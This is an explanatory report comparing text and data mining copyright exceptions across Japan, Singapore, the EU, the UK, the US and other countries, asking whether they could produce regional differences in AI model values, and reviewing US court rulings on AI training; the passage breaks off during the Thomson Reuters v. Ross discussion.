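# Text and data mining laws and regional differences in AI values

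## How copyright rules on training data could reach a model's values

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data to extract patterns. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive defines it broadly, as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to produce information such as trends or correlations. Copyright matters here because a computer has to copy a work before analysing it, and copyright gives the owner control over copying. Some countries have statutes that let people copy protected works for mining without the owner's permission. In the United States, judges decide whether such copying is allowed, and most countries have no rule specifically for mining.

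These rules now matter a great deal to companies that build AI language models, which are trained on copies of books, articles and web pages. A less obvious worry is that the rules could unintentionally influence what AI systems favour and reject. If developers in one country can legally train on text that developers elsewhere must leave out, the resulting models might give systematically different answers to questions on which people disagree.

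### Why training a model involves copying

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025 as a pre-publication version, describes how developers copy works at each stage from download through training. Developers collect the works with crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) or take a ready-made collection such as Common Crawl, an open archive of more than 250 billion pages. They make another copy each time they move the files between storage systems, convert them to other formats, filter out duplicates and junk, or save the filtered subsets. Before training, they load the dataset onto fast storage. During training, the machines briefly copy the works again as the model processes them in batches.

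In the Office's view, assembling such a dataset clearly involves the owner's exclusive right of reproduction, even if the files are deleted afterwards. Most of the companies and scholars who sent in comments agreed or did not dispute this. They disagreed about whether a finished model also contains copies of its training texts. The answer matters for lawsuits, but a rule that prevents the first download limits what the model can learn from either way.

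A developer therefore needs either permission or a legal defence. One defence is a text and data mining (TDM) exception, a statutory rule that lets someone copy protected works for mining without the rightholder's permission. Another is fair use, a US defence that courts decide case by case using four statutory factors. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, warns against equating mining with training. She argues that mining may be part of training, but that training also involves acts a mining exception does not cover.

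Exceptions often require lawful access, which means the developer must have obtained the copy legally and not, say, from a pirate site. The EU's general exception also lets rightholders opt out by stating that their works may not be mined, which EU law calls a reservation of rights. The most common way to opt out is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists which pages named crawlers may fetch. A newspaper can use it to admit a search engine's crawler and turn away one that collects AI training text. A crawler follows the file only if its operator has programmed it to. European courts have not agreed on whether an opt-out needs a machine-readable file of this kind. Rosati reports that a Hamburg court considered an ordinary sentence on the website sufficient.

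### What a model learns, and when

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. The Copyright Office illustrates the task with Dickens: after "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", a good model gives "foolishness" a high probability. The training software compares the prediction with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more likely. In symbols, pretraining looks for weights θ that make this sum as large as possible over the whole corpus:

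Σ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and p_θ is the probability the model gives it. Every text in the corpus adds its own terms to the sum, so a text that the law keeps out adds none. This is the basic reason to think copyright could affect a model's behaviour. But if thousands of other texts contain the same patterns, the model will learn them anyway, and the missing text will have almost no effect.

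Post-training comes later and uses far less data. At this stage, developers deliberately shape how the model behaves towards users. They show it examples of good answers, reward the outputs that human raters prefer, or have it revise its answers to follow a list of written principles. Different companies can carry out the two stages. For instance, Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models.

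### What "model values" means

Model values are stable patterns in what a model endorses, refuses or ranks higher on questions where people disagree. The term describes behaviour, whether or not the model has inner experience. A pattern counts as stable if it persists when the question is reworded and appears again on related questions.

In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018), the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski imagines a teenager asking an AI assistant whether she might be queer. The assistant has been trained only on works published before 1923, in which "queer" means strange or, from the 1890s, is a slur for gay men. Its training data would not include "queer" as a term of pride or the acronym LGBTQ, so it could not give her a useful answer.

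That assistant fails largely through ignorance, so the example doesn't yet show a difference in values. Two assistants that both know the modern meaning of the word could still answer her differently. One might tell her that many people her age wonder about this and that she doesn't need to settle it now. The other might advise her to put the feeling aside and speak to a religious leader. Both answers are informed, but they rest on different judgements about what is good for her. If this difference persists across many such questions, the two models differ in values.

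### The claim as a chain of five links

To get from a copyright statute to a difference of that kind, five things have to be true:

1. Laws differ. Countries set different conditions for copying protected text to train a model. The EU has its statutory opt-out, for example, while US courts weigh fair use case by case.
2. The difference binds the developer. A country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country, a principle called territoriality. A developer that copies and trains abroad, or starts from another company's finished model, may never meet the stricter rule.
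3. The difference changes the corpus. The text has to be really absent. If the developer buys a licence, or if the same material sits on another site that has not opted out, the corpus stays much as it was.
4. The changed corpus changes behaviour. The change has to show up on contested questions. A model that knows fewer recent novels has lost something, but it has not necessarily acquired different values.
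5. Post-training does not erase the change. Whatever pretraining leaves behind has to survive the stage at which developers set out to shape behaviour.

The regional claim fails if any link fails, so it is more fragile than it sounds. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. But because the claim needs every link, good evidence for one, such as proof that two statutes differ, settles little about the models' values.

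If every large developer avoided the strict rules by training abroad, copyright law would not cause regional differences, but a single cautious developer that used only licensed and out-of-copyright text might still produce an unusual model. Models from two regions may also differ for reasons unrelated to copyright, so a difference between them does not prove that copyright law caused it.

Copyright law does affect some developers. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) describes publicly funded European consortia that are building open language models amid copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty. EU law gives research organisations their own mining exception, which rightsholders cannot opt out of as they can with the general one. Yet Open Future reports that training projects at research institutions routinely move away from the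 research exception. Doubts about a law can therefore limit a project as much as the law's wording does.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, contains evidence both for and against the later links. It describes pretraining as particularly sensitive to policies on access to training data, because that stage uses so much of it. But it finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A developer that does more work after pretraining has more opportunities to overwrite what the model learned from the corpus, although a gain in mathematical skill is not evidence that the model's values have changed.

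Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model. The Copyright Office cites Chunting Zhou and colleagues, who suggested in 2023 that a language model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining. It contrasts them with Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues, who in 2024 called a broader version of that idea an oversimplification at best. Both statements concern knowledge and ability, but post-training could change which side of a moral dispute a model recommends even if the model kept everything it had learned about the dispute.

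### Where the idea came from

Levendowski, then a teaching fellow at New York University's law school, linked copyright to AI behaviour four years before ChatGPT. Her paper opened with word2vec, a 2013 Google tool that represents how words relate to one another. It could complete analogies such as "Beijing is to China as Warsaw is to Poland". In 2016 researchers from Boston University and Microsoft found that it also matched "man" with "computer programmer" and "woman" with "homemaker". Google had trained it on news articles, which it could use at low legal risk because it had negotiated licences with news agencies after one of them sued. Google released the tool but not the articles, so outsiders could neither look for the source of the bias nor add other texts to correct it.

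Levendowski argued that legal risk influences which data developers choose. At the time, no court had decided whether copying works to train AI was infringement, and she put the possible cost at up to $150,000 for each infringing copy. Few developers could afford that risk. The biggest companies had other ways to get data. Facebook could gather it from its own users, and IBM could buy it through partnerships and acquisitions. She argued that everyone else had reason to use "biased, low-friction data", her term for material that is easy to get and unlikely to provoke a lawsuit, even when its biases are well known.

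Her standard example is the Enron emails, 1.6 million messages among employees of a Texas energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. A US regulator put them online in 2003, and AI researchers have used them ever since, although they are hardly representative of how people write to each other. Many of the emails are probably still under copyright, but developers use them anyway because nobody expects former Enron employees to sue. Developers therefore respond to the likelihood of a lawsuit as well as to the text of the law. Two countries with identical statutes could end up with different training data if copyright owners sue more readily in one of them.

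Levendowski found the same problem in more respectable sources. Most books whose copyright has expired date from a time when publishers printed few women, Black or openly gay authors. Wikipedia is openly licensed, but a 2011 survey put the share of women among its editors at 8.5 per cent (other researchers later estimated about 16 per cent). She proposed that US courts treat training as fair use, so that developers could add protected works to dilute the biased sources or choose particular works to fill known gaps.

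Fast Forward Labs' *bias mitigation using the copyright doctrine of fair use* (2017), a response that appeared before Levendowski's article was formally published, accepted the legal analysis but doubted the benefit. It argued that wider access might reduce bias but was very unlikely to fix it, and that there was no reason to think recent textbooks would be less biased than Wikipedia. This is a good objection, and Levendowski's own opening example supports it. The news articles used to train word2vec were copyrighted, professionally edited and licensed, yet the tool still absorbed their stereotypes. She conceded that protected works are not neutral either. She also noted that voice assistants had at first failed on basic questions about menstruation and sexual assault, even though their makers had access to modern text.

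The objection weakens the regional claim less than it weakens Levendowski's proposal, which depends on the excluded texts being better than the ones developers were already using. Models could diverge by region as long as the excluded texts differ in ways that bear on contested questions.

In other respects, the regional claim goes further than what she set out to show. She compared rich and poor developers under one country's law, while the regional claim depends on a comparison between countries. Her remedy suggests a way to extend the argument. If courts in one country accept training as fair use while another country keeps its restrictions, only developers in the second remain under pressure to use low-risk data. The technology has also changed. A tool like word2vec had no post-training stage, so a bias in its corpus could pass straight into its output. Modern assistants go through post-training,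 which is designed to change their behaviour.

### Later versions of the claim

In *Text- and data mining beyond borders* (2024), Anke Moerland, a professor of intellectual property at Maastricht University, compared the EU, US and Japanese rules and asked for a system that still pays human authors, whether through lawful access, a levy or a statutory licence. She added that no region gains from being left out of AI training, because everyone has an interest in dominant models that draw on "norms and values, cultural heritage, political systems, etc. from all regions".

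Her concern was about dominant models, the ones people use everywhere, rather than separate models for each region. If European publishers withhold their texts from a dominant model, it may reflect European norms less well, but it will do so for users in Tokyo and Chicago as much as for users in Paris. Copyright law would then have affected the model's values without creating differences between regions. Regional differences would also require developers to train separate models under separate rules, and people in each region to use the local one.

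Bartłomiej Biga's *The Battle for Data* (2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, is closer to that second picture. Biga argues that legal restrictions on mining make it impossible or too risky to digitise and curate archives of local knowledge, so countries with restrictive rules give up the chance to develop models "capable of understanding their own cultural and linguistic contexts". Meta, which funded the research, stands to gain from looser rules because it trains its own language models and has had to defend its use of copyrighted books in court.

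The funding is a reason to look at what Biga has measured, though it does not make his argument wrong. His headline figures are projections of GDP. In his central scenario, the EU's opt-out system preserves €942 billion of potential additional GDP by 2035 compared with a system in which developers must ask permission first, while an exception with no restrictions would deliver €1.2 trillion. These figures do not measure whether a model understands Polish or Italian culture. Even a model that understands a culture may not share its values, since it could explain a country's customs well and still advise its users by the standards of another country.

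*Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026), from the Policy Center for the New South, makes a similar argument about laws other than copyright. It argues that privacy protection in the EU and information control in China could turn national datasets into "ideological data silos" and lead to models that reflect national worldviews and perpetuate biases about other peoples. This complicates any test of the copyright claim, because a Chinese and a European model could disagree for these reasons even if their developers had worked under identical copyright rules.

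## Establishing what each country's law allows

A country's copyright law can be permissive about some kinds of copying for AI training and strict about others. Singapore lets a company mine a news site even if the publisher has asked AI crawlers to stay away, but does not let it bypass a paywall. Countries' laws differ mainly in who may mine and for what purpose, whether rightholders can opt out, whether a contract can override what the statute permits, and what kind of access to the text the developer needs.

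The answers below apply to a developer that copies text inside the country concerned.

### Who may mine, and for what purpose

Japan adopted the world's first copyright exception for text and data mining in 2009 and still has one of the broadest. *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* (Ueno, 2024) considers it more robust than its foreign counterparts, partly because anyone may rely on it for any kind of analysis. Ueno is a law professor at Waseda University who helped write the government's guidance on the subject, and he has promoted Japan for years as a paradise for machine learning.

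Japan's current rule is Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, which gives companies the same freedom as universities. In the English translation by CRIC (2026), a Japanese copyright information centre, it lets people exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if their purpose is not to "enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work", or to let someone else enjoy them. Running statistics on 100,000 novels is not enjoyment in this sense, as reading one for pleasure would be, and the article lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use.

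This enjoyment test is harder to apply to a generative model, because people may read what it produces. In March 2024, after receiving almost 25,000 public comments, a subcommittee of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance called the "General Understanding on AI and Copyright". In the subcommittee's view, a developer can have two purposes at once, and the exception does not apply if one of them is enjoyment. Its example is a developer who trains an existing model further to make it output the original expression of particular works. AXIES, an association for computing in Japanese universities, lists intentional overtraining as a case of this kind.

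Ordinary pretraining has no such aim, and occasional reproduction of a passage does not prove that the developer had one. Under the guidance, reproduction can count as evidence only if it is "remarkably" frequent. Ueno recounts that the subcommittee added "remarkably" after he warned that companies might otherwise think they had to prevent any frequent overlap to keep the exception. Other Japanese scholars go further and treat all data analysis as passing the test, because the article names it as an example.

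Article 30-4 also has a proviso that withdraws the exception if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The subcommittee could not agree on its scope. Suppose a developer trains a model only on Studio Ghibli films, and the model then floods the market with pictures in the studio's style. Most members thought the proviso would not apply, because copyright does not protect a style. Several disagreed, and the guidance records their view in its main text.

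Singapore's exception dates from 2021 and covers "computational data analysis". Section 243 of its Copyright Act defines this to include using a work as an example of a type of information to improve a computer program. The statute gives the example of using images to train a program to recognise images. The minister who introduced the bill told parliament that the exception would cover AI training, both commercial and non-commercial.

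He also told parliament that such analysis treats works as data points and makes no use of their expression. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) finds that the statute does not limit the exception to analysis of that kind, and doubts that such a limit could work. A model learns from word choice and word order, which are also how an author expresses an idea, so a developer could hardly use the data without using the expression. The Academy concludes that pretraining appears to fall within the statute's definition of computational data analysis.

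However, a developer may share its copies only so that others can verify the results or collaborate on related research. A company that hires a contractor to do all the analysis may therefore lose the protection. The Academy recommends an amendment to fix this.

The EU has two exceptions, both in *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Article 3 is for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and museums, that mine for scientific research. Article 4 is for everyone else and covers any purpose, including profit. As Rosati recounts, the European Commission's 2016 proposal contained only the research exception. The wider one was added during the negotiations, first as optional for member states and finally as mandatory.

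Lawyers disagree about whether Article 4 covers training itself. Jonathan Band, an American copyright lawyer, argues that it would easily apply to training generative models because it is not limited to research. Rosati argues that no existing exception fully covers unlicensed training. They disagree because the statute permits copying for "text and data mining" but does not mention training. A German appeals court left the question open in December 2025, when it applied Article 4 to preparing a dataset and expressly limited its ruling to that.

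The UK's exception is much narrower. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, added in 2014, lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. The researcher doesn't have to belong to a university, but a company can't rely on the exception to train a language model it plans to sell access to.

British governments have tried more than once to change this. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office announced a new exception for mining for any purpose, but ministers dropped the plan the following year for lack of support. In December 2024 a different government consulted on an exception similar to the EU's Article 4, with an opt-out. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses, and well-known artists campaigned against the idea. In March 2026 the government dropped this exception as its preferred option,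 but left the question open until it had more evidence. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in its review *Can AI training result in copyright infringement?* (2026), published the next month, that it was unclear whether UK law would move in that direction soon.

The United States has no mining exception for copyright. A developer there has to rely on fair use, for which section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976 lists four factors that a court must consider:

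1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the person used, and how substantial that part was
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

These factors leave room for argument, and section 107 gives no formula for weighing them. A company that trains a commercial model normally copies whole works, which does not help it on the first or third factor, but it can reply that it uses them for a very different purpose from the one their authors intended. The second factor may favour a developer that copies news reports over one that copies poems. The fourth depends on facts about sales and licences that may not exist until years after the copying. A developer therefore has to copy works before it can find out whether its use was fair.

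### Whether rightholders can opt out

Of the five laws, only the EU's has an opt-out written into an exception that commercial developers can use. The text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the directive applies only if the rightholder has not expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The directive gives machine-readable notice as one example of a valid opt-out, but the German statute that implements it requires machine-readable notice for works published online.

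This can happen because a directive doesn't apply to developers directly. It requires each of the 27 member states to write its own exception, and the national texts vary. In December 2025, the appeals court in Hamburg required an opt-out to be machine-readable, although the lower court had been ready to accept one written in ordinary language. Even machine-readable notices have no agreed technical standard, according to Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation.

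A university that mines for scientific research under Article 3 can ignore an opt-out. Two European developers could therefore have different obligations when the same website opts out through its robots.txt file.

In January 2026 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee called for fair payment when developers use protected works. In March the full Parliament argued in a resolution that existing copyright law is insufficient and called for new legislation on issues including licensing and infringement. The resolution did not amend the directive, and only the Commission can formally propose such legislation, so developers still have to work with Article 4 as it stands.

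Singapore's exception has no opt-out. According to the Academy, a robots.txt file has no legal force there because it cannot keep crawlers out and so does not count as a technical control on access. The Academy considered whether the law should give these files legal effect. One argument in favour is that publishers could keep their pages open to readers while refusing to let developers copy them. But the Academy warned that site operators might block AI training by default, which would undermine the exception. It also noted that Singapore law voids the same refusal when it is written into a contract.

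Japan's position is less clear than "no opt-out" suggests. The proviso on unreasonable prejudice certainly applies to a database that someone has organised for mining and is selling for that purpose. The 2024 guidance builds on this case. If a newspaper shows articles on its website and also charges for an API, an interface through which software can fetch them in a form ready for analysis, a developer that copies the web pages in bulk to avoid paying may lose the exception. The developer may also lose it if the newspaper blocks AI crawlers and there are signs, such as earlier licensing deals, that the newspaper plans to sell a mining database.

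The Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025) relies on this passage to argue that AI companies should comply with robots.txt. Ueno reads it much more narrowly. In his view, the developer in these examples can infringe only the copyright in the database, which protects a creative selection or arrangement of articles, and not the copyright in the articles themselves. Even to infringe the database copyright, the developer has to copy enough to reproduce the newspaper's selection. His reading follows the guidance closely, since the subcommittee added the phrase "in relation to the relevant database work" late in the drafting. The publishers concede that Article 30-4 has no explicit opt-out.

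A block does have direct legal effect on some AI search services. Article 47-5 lets these services show small parts of a work, but its regulations remove that permission if the owner has prohibited collection through robots.txt. This affects the text a service may quote in its answers but does not change the rules for pretraining.

The publishers also complain that several companies ignore their files and that others hide the names of their crawlers, which a publisher needs to write the instruction. In August 2026 the Japanese government turned to a related problem, secrecy about training data. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes draft rules that ask developers to disclose how they collect training data. The rules also cover foreign companies that offer AI services in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms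 to disclose learning data* (2026). Amber V (2026) reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that the government then adopted the rules, though the public was sceptical because they are not binding. The rules leave Article 30-4 unchanged.

Neither the UK nor the US has a statutory opt-out. In the UK, a commercial developer needs a licence, so the owner does not have to opt out. In the US, a publisher's refusal does not automatically affect fair use, but a publisher that sells licences for AI training can cite them when a court considers the market for its work.

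### Whether a contract can override the exception

Many websites and databases have terms of use that forbid mining. If those terms bind a developer, a publisher can create its own opt-out even where the statute has none.

Singapore has the strongest rule against contract terms that restrict data mining. Section 187 makes a term void to the extent that it excludes or restricts computational data analysis, directly or indirectly, so a publisher cannot enforce a term that allows only non-commercial analysis. Under another section, the publisher cannot avoid the rule by choosing foreign law to govern the contract. Terms that control access, such as a ban on entering the private parts of a site, remain valid. The Academy admits that access terms are hard to separate from restrictions on analysis online, because a developer cannot copy a page that it may not open.

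In the EU, whether a contract can forbid mining depends on which exception the developer uses. Article 7 of the directive makes terms that conflict with Article 3 unenforceable, so a publisher cannot use a subscription contract to stop a university from mining journals that its researchers can already read. Article 7 does not mention Article 4, the exception that companies rely on, so a company with the same subscription has to follow a contract term that forbids mining.

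UK law also makes such terms unenforceable, but only where they would prevent the non-commercial research that section 29A permits. Japan's Article 30-4 does not deal with contracts, and Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works* describes a continuing debate there about whether terms of use can restrict what copyright law allows. Section 107 in the US does not deal with contracts either, so an American developer could win on fair use and still face a claim for breach of contract.

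### What access is required

Most mining exceptions require lawful access, and Singapore's defines it more carefully than most. Section 244, as reproduced in LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*, gives two examples of a developer without lawful access, one that circumvented a paywall and one that broke a database's valid terms of use. The Academy thinks the second example may not work as intended, because breaking a contract is not normally unlawful in itself, and it recommends an amendment to settle the matter. It also notes that access appears to matter only when the developer makes the copy, so a developer can still train on its copy of an open article that a newspaper later puts behind a paywall.

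Under a separate condition, the developer can use a pirated copy if it does not know that the copy is infringing. If the copy came from a flagrantly infringing website, the developer must also show that it did not know the site was flagrantly infringing and could not reasonably have known. A company that downloads a well-known pirate library fails that test.

The EU's exceptions cover works the developer has lawful access to. The directive's preamble includes content that is freely available online, but Mazzi and Di Lazzaro, in *A Comparative Framework For AI Regulatory Policy*, report that Slovenia did not expressly write this into its national rules, which they warn could put Slovenian developers at a disadvantage. They also cite an argument that Article 3 should protect a research organisation that behaves lawfully even if someone else uploaded the text illegally. The UK requires the person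 doing the analysis to have lawful access.

Japan has no such condition, as Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) confirms, and neither does section 107 of US copyright law. Section 1201 of the US law forbids breaking technical locks on protected works. Band describes an exemption that lets university researchers break these locks to mine films and literary works for scholarship or teaching. Commercial developers cannot use this exemption.

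### Five texts under five laws

The table applies these rules to a company that copies text without a licence into a dataset for pretraining a commercial language model. The company makes the copy in the country named at the top of the column. The entries cover only this copying, so they do not settle the European argument about training itself.

| Text | Japan | Singapore | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
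| Open news article | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Unsettled |
| Same article with a robots.txt opt-out | Allowed; unsettled for bulk copying if the publisher sells a mining database | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Unsettled |
| Paywalled article, with the paywall circumvented | Unsettled | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Book knowingly taken from a pirate site | Allowed | Barred | Barred | Barred | Unsettled |
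| Public-domain book | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Japan's exception has no lawful-access condition, but another article of its Copyright Act treats breaking a technical access control as infringement unless this does the owner no unreasonable harm. The paywalled article is therefore unsettled. The pirated book counts as allowed because Article 30-4 sets no condition on where a copy came from. An owner could still invoke the proviso, and the guidance tells developers not to collect text from sites they know to be pirate sites. It warns that doing so may make them more likely to be liable if the model later produces infringing text.

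The American entry for the paywalled article depends on section 1201 and assumes that the paywall is a real technical barrier. Some paywalls only hide text that the site has already sent to the reader's browser, and lawyers could dispute whether section 1201 covers those. The other American entries depend on fair use, which courts have begun to rule on.

Different facts can change a whole row. If the company pays for a subscription and does not circumvent any access controls, Singapore allows it to copy the paywalled article, even if the subscription terms forbid mining. The EU allows this only if the publisher has not reserved its rights. The UK still bars the copying because the model is commercial. A British university doing non-commercial research could copy the first three texts if it had lawful access to them.

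The second row matters most for regional values. Publishers choose whether to opt out, so the text missing from a European dataset may differ systematically from the text that remains. A rule against pirated books has a different effect because a developer can often buy the same books.

### When copyright runs out

The last row looks simple only because the table assumes the book is in the public domain everywhere. Copyright in the EU, the UK and Singapore generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. India protects a work for 60 years after the author's death and China for 50. Japan extended its term from 50 years to 70 in 2018 and Canada did the same in 2022, but neither revived expired copyrights. In the US, the term for older books usually runs from publication and can last 95 years.

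Leaving aside special rules for foreign works, a developer in 2026 can generally use the works of authors who died by the end of a cutoff year, which is 1955 in the EU, 1965 in India, 1967 in Japan, 1971 in Canada and 1975 in China. In the US, it can use books published before 1931. A Chinese developer that used only old books could include authors who died up to about twenty years later than those a European developer could use. This makes little difference to a model trained mainly on recent web pages, but it could noticeably affect a permitted-only model, which is trained only on text its developer considers licensed, in the public domain or not opted out.

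### Countries that have not settled the question

India may adopt a system unlike any of the five. Its authorities have proposed a mandatory blanket licence that would let AI companies train on protected works in return for royalties paid to a new collecting body. Cullen International reports no date for a decision. Owners could not refuse, so the proposal resembles Japan's rule more than the EU's in what a dataset could contain, although Japan's rule does not require companies to pay owners.

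Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. A developer there needs a licence unless its copying fits one of the narrow purposes that Australian law accepts as fair dealing. Canada also relies on fair dealing, which covers research but has no specific provision for mining. Its government's consultation on generative AI and copyright closed in January 2024.

South Korea has an open-ended defence similar to American fair use, but Rosati doubts that it would cover commercial training as a whole. Israel also has a fair use clause, and its Ministry of Justice concluded in a December 2022 opinion that fair use would generally cover training on protected works. The exception was a dataset drawn from a single author in order to compete with that author. The opinion is official guidance and does not bind the courts as a statute would.

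Chinese copyright law has no express exception for mining. DLA Piper notes that one court suggested training could be lawful if the developer does not aim to use a work's original expression and does not unreasonably harm its owner. Copyright owners can sue AI services that break copyright law, and Chinese regulators can also act against them.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would let research bodies, museums and libraries mine text and data for non-commercial purposes. Commercial developers would have to pay, and copyright owners could forbid the use of their works. The bill then went to the lower house. If it became law in that form, Brazil would combine an opt-out with compulsory payment, which none of the five main laws does.

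### How many countries allow training

In July 2026 Cullen International compared 14 jurisdictions and found that four explicitly allow developers to use copyrighted material for AI training: the EU, Japan, Singapore and the US. Most of the others prohibit it, are still debating it or have not addressed it in law.

The US does not belong on that list. Its fair use statute lists four factors for a judge to weigh and does not mention mining or training. A developer may well win under those factors, but permission that depends on the outcome of a lawsuit is not explicit. Mazzi and Di Lazzaro describe the application of fair use to AI training as unsettled, and Band says the US has no mining exception. Without the US, the count is three of 14.

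Even three is a generous count of the jurisdictions that explicitly permit AI training, if "explicitly" has its ordinary meaning. The EU directive permits text and data mining, and Japan's Article 30-4 permits data analysis. Only Singapore's exception mentions training a computer program, and it does so in an example about images.

What ends up in a dataset depends partly on whether a commercial developer can copy an open news article after the publisher has objected. Japan and Singapore allow this by statute, though there is doubt about mining databases in Japan. The EU does not allow it, and in the US the answer depends on the courts.

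## Reading what the courts have decided

Courts in the United States, Germany and India have ruled on copying for AI training, and an adviser to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has published his opinion. They answered different questions, and few of their answers bind anyone but the parties. A ruling by an American district court, where federal cases start, does not bind other judges, even those on the same court. A federal appeals court binds the district courts in its circuit, which is a group of states. In Germany, a regional court's judgment settles only the dispute before it. Every court in the EU must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation of a directive.

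### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in San Francisco. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It kept the files in a central library and used selections from it for training.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. American judges ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original, and Alsup called this one "exceedingly transformative". The authors feared a flood of competing books written by AI. He compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and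 Anthropic ran filters to prevent that. Alsup said the case would have been different if users had received such copies.

He also accepted the scanning, because each file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought, but he did not accept the pirated library. Anthropic had kept those books whether or not it meant to train on them, and in his view a later fair use could not excuse how it had obtained them.

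Alsup then let the authors represent other owners whose books were in two of the pirate libraries, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before trial. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement works out to roughly $3,100 for each of about 482,000 books, before lawyers' fees. Damages could in theory have passed $72 billion at the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work.

Alsup had already found the training itself fair, and Anthropic paid because of where it had obtained the books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the settlement as a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. The settlement also gives Anthropic no licence for the future, and copyright owners can still sue over what Claude produces.

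Only books registered on time with the U.S. Copyright Office qualified for payment. Many foreign books are never registered, so their copyright owners got nothing, even though Anthropic may have downloaded their books from the same sites. The legal risk of copying a book therefore depended partly on whether it was registered in the United States.

Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. Under the ruling, a developer can train on any book it buys. At $20 each, one copy of every book in the settlement would cost less than $10 million, so the ruling restricts how a large company gets books far more than which books it can use.

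### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge on the same district court, also ruled for a developer but disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries. Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on the training claim, meaning he decided it without a trial because he saw no factual dispute for a jury to resolve.

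Chhabria decided the case on the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the work. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but even an expert who tried to make it do so could not get more than about 50 words from any of them. They also argued that they had lost licence fees, which Chhabria thought was circular. Every fair use costs the owner a fee it might otherwise have charged, so if the lost fee counted as harm, the factor would always favour the owner.

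He then set out an argument he thought could win many such cases, although these authors had barely made it. A model trained on books can help people write endless competing books, which could lower sales of the originals even if no new book copies a sentence from them. He called this market dilution. Readers would still want Robert Caro's famous book about Lyndon Johnson, he wrote as an example, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose buyers. The U.S. Copyright Office had raised the same concern a month earlier.

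Alsup had rejected that argument with his comparison to schoolchildren. Chhabria replied that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing books. They disagreed about what kind of harm copyright law should prevent. Authors have always faced rivals who learned from their books, and copyright doesn't protect anyone from a new book that takes only ideas. But the statute requires courts to consider how the *use* affects the market, and here the use is copying whole books to build the machine that produces the rivals. An author who relies on dilution would still have to prove it, for example by showing that AI-written romances had displaced human ones.

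The judges also differed on piracy. Alsup treated the downloaded library as a separate use from training. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads together with their purpose, training Llama. He said the pirate source was relevant but did not defeat fair use on the evidence he had. He left open a separate claim that Meta had passed pieces of the books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

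The ruling covers only the thirteen authors who sued, and Chhabria wrote that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. Treating it as permission to use pirate libraries would be reckless. The ruling also makes training on bought books somewhat riskier than it looks under Bartz, especially for genre fiction and other books that a model can imitate in bulk.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

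On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit issued a ruling that Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. The case concerned a search engine for lawyers made by a start-up called Ross Intelligence. Users asked legal questions in plain language, and it answered with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which anyone may copy.

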